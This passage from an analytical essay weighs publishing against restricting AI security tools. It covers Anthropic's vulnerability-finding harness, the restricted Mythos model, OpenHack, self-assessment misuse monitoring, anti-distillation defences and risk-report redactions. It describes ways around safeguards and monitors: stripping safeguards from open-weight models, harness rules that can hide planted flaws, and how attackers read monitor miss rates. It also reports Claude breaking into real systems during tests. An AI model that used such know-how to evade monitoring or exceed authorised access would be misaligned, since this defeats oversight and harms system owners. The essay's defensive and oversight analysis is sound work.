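A leak would also matter less over time, because people with the right skills could rebuild much of the material from public tools. The restrictions therefore mainly slow down people who would struggle to do the work themselves, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe thought gains most from publication.

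### Researchers without a well-known institution

Carter and Butchello found that checks on applicants' legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a young company in Nairobi may have as good a reason to apply as a doctoral student at a famous university, but lack the student's institutional email address, publications and biosafety officer. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check.

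Flexibility also allows a committee to make exceptions for its friends. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to set clear and objective criteria in advance for its own collection of biological AI tools, and discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. IBBIS could remain flexible and still have clear criteria by publishing them along with several kinds of evidence that would satisfy each one, such as a reference from a national laboratory in place of a publication record.

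Some scientists may not want to apply. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they revealed their interests. Others might not trust a platform run by the US government, so having the gatekeeper in Geneva is an advantage.

Universities also give their staff little reason to restrict access to their work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, says it took years to persuade these committees to count open-source software as an achievement. Most still wouldn't give the same credit for a tool released under managed access, and a hosted tool costs money to maintain for years. A young scientist who builds a risky tool therefore has a career incentive to put all of it online.

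## AI tools that find software flaws

IBBIS publishes its screening program but makes scientists apply for data that show how to get past such programs. In 2026 Anthropic took a similar approach with its AI tools for finding software flaws. It published a harness, the code that gives an AI model its tools, steps and checks for a task, but at first gave only selected organisations access to its most capable model. Security specialists were already familiar with this kind of choice because for decades they have published tools that can be used for both attack and defence.

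### Open tools before AI

Fuzzers are the least controversial example. Around 1990, Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed at least a quarter of them. They gave away the program they used. Google now runs fuzzers free of charge on many open-source projects. An attacker can run the same fuzzer on the same code, but the developer can run it before each release and usually fix what it finds.

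Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, helps attackers more directly because it is a collection of working exploits. A company can use it to check that a patch worked, and a criminal who couldn't write an exploit can use it to break in. Most of its exploits are for flaws that vendors have already patched, so people who update late are most at risk.

In a 2024 post about open AI models, the US agency CISA wrote that open security tools help defenders more than adversaries. CISA was describing what specialists believe, not a measured effect.

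In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, listed 129 open offensive tools and searched malware samples and published reports for signs that attackers had used them. State-backed groups and ordinary criminals both used them widely, especially libraries that hide code in another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. They rarely used the open tools for stealing passwords, and Litvak thought this was because criminal forums offered better ones.

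Litvak's map shows that open tools save attackers work. It doesn't show how much more attackers can do with them, since a state-backed group could often have written its own, and it leaves out what defenders gained. Litvak suggested that the tools' authors make the code harder for unskilled people to use, or leave unusual values in it so that defenders could recognise unmodified copies. He didn't ask them to stop publishing.

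### What Anthropic's harness does

In May 2026 Anthropic offered its tools for finding software flaws to qualifying customers on request. Within weeks it also put a version on GitHub. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) contains both written instructions for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and an automated pipeline for finding memory errors in C and C++ programs. These errors let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it.

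Suppose a company wants to check a library that opens audio files. The pipeline has seven stages:

1. Build: the pipeline compiles the library with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program and reports an error when it misuses memory.
2. Recon: an agent (a model that works through a task using tools) reads the code and divides it into areas, so that later agents don't all find the same flaw.
3. Find: several agents work in parallel, each writing malformed audio files until one crashes the library three times out of three.
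4. Verify: another agent tries the file on a fresh copy of the library. It receives only the file, without the first agent's explanation.
5. Dedupe: an agent compares the crash with flaws already on the list and drops duplicates.
6. Report: an agent describes how an attacker could reach the flaw, what they could do with it and how serious it is.
7. Patch: when the user asks for a fix, an agent writes one. Other agents check that the code still compiles, that the file no longer crashes it, that the library's own tests pass and that they can't get around the fix.

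The fourth stage keeps persuasive but wrong explanations from becoming reports by checking whether the library crashes again. Many flaws don't cause a crash, however. For example, a website that shows one customer another customer's invoice keeps running normally. Anyone who adapts the harness to such flaws has to choose another sign that an attack worked.

The pipeline runs untrusted code, so Anthropic puts every agent in a sandbox built with gVisor, which separates programs from the computer's operating system. The agents can connect only to Claude. The pipeline won't start outside the sandbox unless the user overrides the check. The sandbox protects the person running the pipeline, but it doesn't stop that person from looking for flaws in someone else's code.

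| Part | In the public repository? |
|---|---|
| Pipeline code, prompts and sandbox scripts | Yes |
| Practice programs with known flaws | Yes |
| Instructions for adapting the pipeline to other languages | Yes, but the user has to do the work |
| A stage that turns a crash into a working attack | No, the pipeline stops at a written analysis |
| The model | No, the user needs access to Claude |
| Safeguards against dangerous requests | No, they are part of Anthropic's service |
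| Maintenance | No, and Anthropic doesn't accept contributions |

Anthropic calls the harness a "reference, not a product" and acknowledges that it doesn't fully solve sorting reports or writing patches. The company sells a maintained alternative, Claude Security, as a hosted service.

Anthropic keeps some control by leaving out the model, because it can block dangerous requests to Claude. But the prompts and code are ordinary files, and a competent programmer could adapt them to an open-weight model without those safeguards.

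Publishing a harness can also help people evade it, much as publishing a spam filter can. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines 12 other open harnesses and identifies 13 kinds of rule that can drop a real flaw, such as one that skips files with unfamiliar extensions. Someone who contributes code to a project could use such a rule to hide a flaw on purpose. A project can reduce this risk by scanning the same code with several harnesses.

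### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use that flaw to crash it. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several other partners, and to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software.

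Anthropic's main reason was to give defenders time to fix as much as possible before other developers built equally capable models, which it expected to happen soon. In its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
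| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic announces Fable 5, a public version that blocks cybersecurity work useful to attackers |
| 12 June to 1 July | A US government directive suspends access to Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but can't give it instructions |
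| 6 October | Security professionals, including individuals, can apply to use Mythos models directly |

The August change separated access to the model's results from access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when a product returns only a patch or an alert. But Claude Security also returns detailed findings, and a description of an unfixed flaw is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic says the product is for code that customers own, but open-source code is easy to copy into a private project, so the arrangement also depends on knowing who the customers are.

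Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of direct access. As in the proposals for biological tools, the checks get stricter as the work gets more dangerous.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of the work |
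| Red Team | Writing exploits, attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also background checks and proof of expertise |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of power grids or flight systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also a review with the US government |

In six months, Anthropic widened access to Mythos models from about fifty organisations to any researcher who can prove their identity and persuade Anthropic that their work is legitimate. It aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. Anthropic can still cut off a user who abuses the access, because nobody downloads the models.

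### Whether the harness or the model provides the uplift

Publishing the harness was fairly safe if the model provides most of the uplift, but if the harness does, Anthropic published the dangerous part. The evidence suggests that a harness matters a great deal for finding flaws, and that the model matters more for turning them into attacks.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued soon after the Mythos announcement that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the flaw in OpenBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in security testing, points out that the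 OpenBSD prompt even told the models which calculation to consider.

Fort's models didn't have to decide where to look. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), none gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. They did better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function.

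Cheap models can report flaws that aren't there. Fort ran six of them three times each on the corrected FreeBSD code. Only one correctly reported every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported every time that it was still there. A harness can help by narrowing the search beforehand and checking the results afterwards. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

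In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured how much a harness helps different models. They used DeepSec, an open harness from Vercel, on a program whose flaws were not yet public. They ran each of four models twice, once with a minimal request to look for vulnerabilities, and once with detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions call each other. They gave each confirmed flaw 2 to 5 points, depending on its severity.

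| Model | Minimal request | Instructions and map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, small | 54 | 100.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, mid-sized | 118 | 160.5 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5, cheap but strong | 258.5 | 309 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four | 305.5 | 311.5 | +2% |

With the fuller harness, Composer scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 did with only the minimal request. Gemma's score nearly doubled, but was still only a third of that GPT-5.5 score. A published harness therefore adds little for somebody who already has the best models and more for somebody who can afford only a cheap one, such as a volunteer maintaining a free software library or a petty criminal.

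Most of the benefit seems to have come from the written instructions. Over two runs each, GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 flaws with the minimal request, 71.5 with the instructions alone, and 42 with the instructions and the map. With so few runs, small differences mean little. Instructions are easy to copy, so a company would struggle to keep them secret once many customers had them.

In a larger comparison of 24 setups, GLM-5.3-Flash found an average of 93.5 flaws for about five cents each, while Claude Opus 5 found 76.5 for $1.34 each. All the setups together found 265 flaws, but the most successful one found only 60.4% of them over two runs. A defender therefore needs several models to find nearly all the flaws, and a single missed flaw is enough for an attacker.

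Semgrep found that changing the harness could make an even bigger difference. In its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), the share of known flaws that one OpenAI model found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. All the flaws were of one type, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws, and 14 of the 16 other setups in the main ranking found more.

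Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it scored Mythos by a different method. The result therefore reflects the product more than the model. Semgrep also sells one of the harnesses it tested.

The choice of model mattered much more in tests of building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test that outside researchers developed. Every model used the same harness and received 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. No other model built such an attack in that harness, though one built two with a private harness.

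Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites, similarly found that other models in its harness identified many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview but stopped before combining them into a working attack.

These results support Anthropic's decision to publish a harness for finding and patching flaws while restricting the model that was best at exploiting them. But the decision will look less cautious as other models improve, because the harness will still be public. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

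### OpenHack

The Dutch security company Hadrian relied on the strength of ordinary models when it published its own workflow on 20 May 2026. It had recently used AI to examine a dozen open-source applications that the Dutch government uses and found hundreds of problems within hours. The worst problem let an outsider read files without logging in, which led to control of a cloud system. Hadrian's *OpenHack* (2026) reports that cheaper models also found this flaw for a few cents per run.

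OpenHack splits a review into narrow questions. It first maps the places where outsiders can send data to the program. It then assigns each question to an "expert", a model with written instructions about one family of flaws. The expert tries to prove or reject a specific weakness at a specific place, and a different agent decides whether the proof is good enough. Users run OpenHack in a coding tool they already have, with any model the tool supports.

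Help Net Security's *OpenHack* quotes Hadrian's chief executive, Rogier Fischer, as saying the tool proved that security teams "don't need Mythos to find critical vulnerabilities". That is plausible, but to estimate the cost of finding a flaw, a team needs to know how often runs succeed as well as what each run costs. If a model finds the flaw once in fifty runs (an invented figure) at five cents a run, the average cost is still only $2.50, but somebody also has to sort through the results of the other 49 runs.

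Hadrian argues that publication was safe because the instructions contain only textbook techniques and attackers already have similar workflows. The first reason is weak, since Hadrian also says that the new part is the workflow, which turns an ordinary model into a reliable reviewer. An inexperienced attacker would lack that workflow. OpenHack asks a person to approve each phase, but attackers can give that approval themselves.

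The second point is stronger if true, because defenders would have more to learn from OpenHack than attackers would. Hadrian gives no evidence of how many attackers have such a workflow, but some probably do, since building one costs little. Hadrian also withheld details of the unpatched flaws it had found, which would have helped attackers much more than the workflow.

### What critics couldn't check

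Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview described impressive discoveries but gave outsiders little evidence for judging how typical they were. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no false-alarm rate and no comparison with existing automated tools. She said in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that withholding the model helped the company's image while making its claims harder to verify.

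Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model reported flaws in correct code, which determines how much expert help its users need. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, whose research he has cited against Anthropic, but this doesn't change the fact that the figures were missing.

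By May, independent firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the AI model Mythos Preview had reported and rated high or critical. Of those checked, 90.6% were real. The share could be lower among the rest if reviewers started with the clearest cases. The figure also leaves out false alarms that the model or its harness had already discarded. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* counted 21,119 possible flaws of all severities that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed.

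Outsiders could check more once Anthropic published a list of the flaws it had reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that after almost five months the list showed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. A withdrawn report isn't necessarily a false alarm, but the number made Garrity doubt Anthropic's success rate. Among flaws with available ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Anthropic also gave inconsistent totals for patched flaws, with 421 on one page and 202 on another.

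Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unfixed flaws, because attackers could use them. It still gives some evidence about the flaws by publishing a hash of each description, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, nobody can tell whether the flaw is real. The reason for hiding details doesn't apply to false-alarm rates, which attackers can't use to break into systems.

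According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, the public version of the model, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a less capable model.

Critics also worried about who was left out. Schneier thought it sensible to start with the largest vendors, since they could patch widely used software before attackers caught up. But fifty companies can't replace the knowledge of specialists in medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software. An attacker with that knowledge could use a similar model to find flaws that Anthropic's partners wouldn't recognise. Schneier called for independent audits, compulsory performance figures and funded access for researchers.

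According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), a security company's success now depends partly on whether an AI company gives it access to the best models, and OpenAI runs its own selective programme.

Anthropic answered some of this by widening access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the June group added organisations in power, water and healthcare, and that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people first, but it puts a small hospital supplier among the last to get access. In August, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

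The October rules let small firms apply for Red Team access without an industry accreditation if they can show, among other things, a year of business registration and two certified testers. Anthropic still decides on the applications, although it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

### Publishing the whole system

DARPA, the US military's research agency, was much more open with its AI Cyber Challenge, requiring the seven finalists to publish their systems as open source. Each system searched large programs for flaws, proved that they were real and wrote patches without human help. In the final round in 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

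The finalists published code for the whole process, but many of their systems relied on commercial models, which remained private. Anyone who reuses such a system has to pay for a model or substitute an open one. A study like Litvak's could show whether attackers have started reusing these systems.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, wants the models to be open as well. It formed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Its statement, *AI security has to be built in the open*, argues that defenders need AI systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. It adds that security depends on far more than the model, including the harness, an agent's permissions and the means of stopping the agent. The alliance wants outsiders to be able to test all of these.

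The alliance adds that open tools keep working when a supplier changes. The government's June directive supports this argument, because it cut defenders off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks. A company with its own copy of an equally good model could have carried on.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that if a developer releases a model as capable as Mythos without strong safeguards, almost anyone will be able to exploit flawed software cheaply. Open weights make any safeguards easy to remove.

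Flaws also take much longer to fix than to find. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. If everybody had the model, attackers could search the same code before maintainers had patched it.

The argument for keeping AI models closed is weaker for models that find flaws than for those that can build complete exploits, because open-weight models can already find many flaws. In Semgrep's test, the open-weight GLM 5.2 found slightly more flaws than Mythos did, with fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. Mythos Preview had a large lead in building complete exploits in May, but Anthropic doesn't expect that lead to last long, so keeping such a model closed mainly gives defenders more time to patch.

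Even the alliance would keep some information private. Under SAFE, its plan for sharing information about AI incidents, organisations would report failures and near misses in confidence. The alliance would tell those affected and share protective measures based on recurring failures.

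## Anthropic's published descriptions of misuse detection

Anyone can run the harness that Anthropic published for finding software flaws. In October 2026 the company described two defences of its own service, one that looks for misuse of Claude and one that stops rivals from copying it. It gave some figures for how well each defence works but released neither. Only Anthropic has the records behind those figures, so outsiders can't check them the way they could test the safety classifier that OpenAI had released.

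### A model that reviews its own conversations

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect violations of its usage policy. A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation again, which is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that screening one Claude model with a smaller one added about 25% to the cost of running it.

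On 16 October Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described a cheaper method:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation.
3. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation.

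Zhang and colleagues give "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation" as an example of the instruction, but only "for illustration", so the real wording may be quite different.

The method needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so it only has to read the new instruction and write a few words. The increase is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. Users don't see the assessment.

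Anthropic trained Claude in two stages to detect misuse. First, Mythos Preview, a stronger model, applied the safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude then practised in simulated conversations, where it earned rewards for spotting violations, categorising them correctly and giving them a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so misuse that both models miss doesn't lower them.

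The figures also don't show how many flags are correct, which depends on how common misuse is. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations (an invented number). Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 1% of the rest, or 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. If the stronger classifier would flag 10,000, the share would be 44%. Staff can't read that many flagged conversations, so they need a good way to choose which to read. Anthropic groups flags by customer organisation and sends its safety team the accounts with repeated serious flags.

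凤凰网 also reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic therefore uses it for later review. This result is useful to other companies, because one that copied the method as a blocking filter would get much less protection than it might expect from the 78% figure.

The cases that self-assessment has found are better evidence that it works. One customer had sent more than 100,000 requests involving serious child abuse violations, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues say that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. But these cases don't show how much misuse it still misses.

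O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model writes the answer and evaluates it. A separate classifier may capture less of the conversation's context, but it doesn't share the main model's mistakes. O'Shei expects companies to use both, partly because self-assessment alone gives their compliance staff no independent check. Anthropic describes self-assessment as one layer among several.

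### The fall in copied data

Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is not inherently nefarious. Google distils its larger Gemini models to make the faster and cheaper Flash versions, and academics often distil commercial models for research.

Anthropic objects to companies covertly distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that this is a safety risk because the copies come close to the abilities of the best models but lack equally strong safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its product.

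Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this data in "reasoning tokens", the text in which Claude works through a problem before answering. The range is wide, since a distiller who used to collect a billion of these tokens would now collect anywhere from 10 million to 100 million.

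Distillers want the reasoning because it makes the copy better. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, describes a test in which a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference makes the full reasoning worth protecting, but a copy can be quite good without it, and a 95% cut in stolen text doesn't make the resulting model 95% worse.

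Anthropic's defence has three layers. It limits how customers can edit and reuse Claude's reasoning, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive. 许's account describes the consequences in much more detail than the measurement.

| Subject | Details in 许's account | Details missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | It fell to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level | How Anthropic counted the tokens, and over what period |
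| Classifier | It wrongly blocks under 0.1% of requests | What share of extraction attempts it misses |
| Accounts | Anthropic banned tens of thousands, some within two hours of an attack | How many bans were mistakes |
| Revenue | Anthropic turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens | How much money it lost |

The most important missing detail is how Anthropic counts extraction, because it can directly count only what it detects. If some distillers became harder to notice, the measured amount would fall even though they were still collecting data. An outsider would need to know whether the 90 to 99% figure includes an estimate for undetected accounts. Anthropic could explain this without revealing its detection methods.

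### What Anthropic redacts from its risk reports

Anthropic also publishes long reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, after removing some passages. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the policy behind these reports.

Anthropic gave two reasons for redactions in an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It said that publishing some of the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, and that other text was commercially sensitive and would not benefit the public enough to justify releasing it. The second reason is harder to accept on trust, because the company is weighing the public's interest against its own.

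A redaction can be a few words or much more. The contents list of Anthropic's February Risk Report includes an item called only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know an appendix is missing but not what it was about. The August report left out an entire incident. Readers know this because Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review rated the incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. The review also suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

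Anthropic published that criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident secret. Publishing it was still useful because people outside the company can now ask about that omission. The review is only weak evidence that the other redactions were justified, since an Anthropic model wrote the review in 24 minutes.

Access to redacted text has varied between reports. Anthropic (2025) gave all the text redacted from its pilot risk report to its technical staff, an internal Stress-Testing Team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It asked the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. It promised some external reviewers the text redacted from its Opus 4.6 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which covers one section of the February Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to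 more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see.

### What each figure is worth to different readers

The same figure can be useful to one reader and nearly worthless to another.

| Published figure | Outside defender | Customer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment finds 78% of flagged conversations, with 1% false positives | A reason to try the method | A warning that Anthropic will flag some harmless conversations | A warning that repeated misuse will probably attract attention |
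| It adds under 2% to computation | Evidence that the method is affordable | Little | A sign that Anthropic can afford to check everyone |
| Distillers collect 90 to 99% less reasoning | Evidence that a defence is possible | Little | A warning that copying Claude has become harder |
| The distillation classifier wrongly blocks under 0.1% | A standard to aim for | An estimate of how often it will block honest work | Almost nothing |

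Other AI companies gain the most from the self-assessment post, because they can build their own version from the description. A small forum would gain less. Anthropic tested four sizes of model, and at a 1% false-positive rate the smallest caught only about 16% of violations, while the largest caught 96%. Anyone who uses a small open model should expect results closer to 16%. The method did work well on unfamiliar kinds of misuse. Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud after Anthropic removed all examples of it from the training data.

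The 78% figure is mostly discouraging for an attacker. If self-assessment had an independent 22% chance of missing each of five harmful conversations, it would miss all five about once in 1,900 cases. The real chance is probably higher, because a model that misses one conversation is likely to miss similar ones. But the published figure doesn't identify the missed conversations. A list of them would be far more useful to an attacker, and also to anyone trying to improve the method.

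Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests blocked by any safeguard whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%. A company that sends 100,000 harmless requests could therefore pay for up to 100 that were wrongly blocked.

Customers can partly check this kind of figure, because they can see when Claude refuses. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 sent harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and counted how many its safety classifier blocked. seconds0 warns that the results are a snapshot, since Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. Outsiders can't run the same test on self-assessment, because users can't see its flags.

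A newer service may give some customers more evidence of how well misuse detection works. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which alerts business customers to misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. A customer with both the alerts and the conversations could have its own staff review a sample of conversations for misuse. The sample would have to include conversations without alerts, or the customer would learn about false alarms but not about missed misuse.

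### Comparison with *Blueprints of Trust*

The partial release that Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed fits these cases well. It would make the design, evaluation methods and governance public and restrict access to thresholds, testers' prompts and known bypasses.

Anthropic's self-assessment post comes fairly close to this. It explains the design and gives results but withholds the exact instruction, which could help someone practise against the system. The distillation figure falls further short if the counting method is secret, because that method is part of the evaluation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) supports a strict standard, warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

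The two also differ on commercial secrets. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that some training data deserves protection, but argue that the industry classifies too much as secret. Anthropic treats commercial sensitivity as a sufficient reason for some redactions. How much readers lose depends on what is withheld. Cunningham and colleagues withheld the size and design of their largest model for commercial reasons, so they could give only illustrative figures for the compute their more efficient classifiers use. Readers could still see that retraining a single layer of a large model takes far less compute than running a second model, and could read the warning that nobody had yet tested these classifiers against attackers who targeted them directly.

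Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want a record that changes with the system. In their hypothetical example, a company discovers that its health chatbot has given dangerous advice. It assigns the hazard a public number, repairs the safeguards and issues a new version of the record explaining what changed. Anthropic's October posts are closer to a description of one point in time. The 78% applies to Fable 5, and Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.1 when it published the figure. A short table with a new row for each model would show whether detection was getting better or worse.

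The proposal has a practical problem because a company would need two versions of the record, a public one and a fuller one for reviewers. Software would fill in the record automatically, including the filter thresholds, which the proposal lists as useful evidence for auditors but would keep from the public.

### Trust and confidential review

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the August report for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself. His view was moderately positive "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the October posts have to make a similar presumption. A careful description, like X's published code, may lead people to trust parts they can't see.

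A company can also publish a misleading number by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The US representative Greg Casar asked which models, dates and kinds of test the search covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. There was also a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of records, and that staff noticed the omission while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

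This is a good argument for confidential outside review, since preparing for the review exposed an error before the reviewer had read the material. It also shows why the reviewer needs to see how a company chose its data, as well as the result. METR's access to redacted passages shows that a company can share such material with a reviewer without publishing it.

So far, though, Anthropic has largely decided what reviewers see. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web published its article.

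An auditor could check the October figures without publishing anything sensitive. For self-assessment, the auditor could take a random sample of conversations, including many that neither classifier had flagged, and have people judge them without seeing the flags. Serious misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be large, and users' privacy would limit who could read it. For distillation, the auditor could recount the extracted tokens from Anthropic's records, then run authorised extraction attempts without telling the detection team and count how many the team caught. The auditor could publish the error rates and the counting rules, and give the missed examples only to Anthropic.
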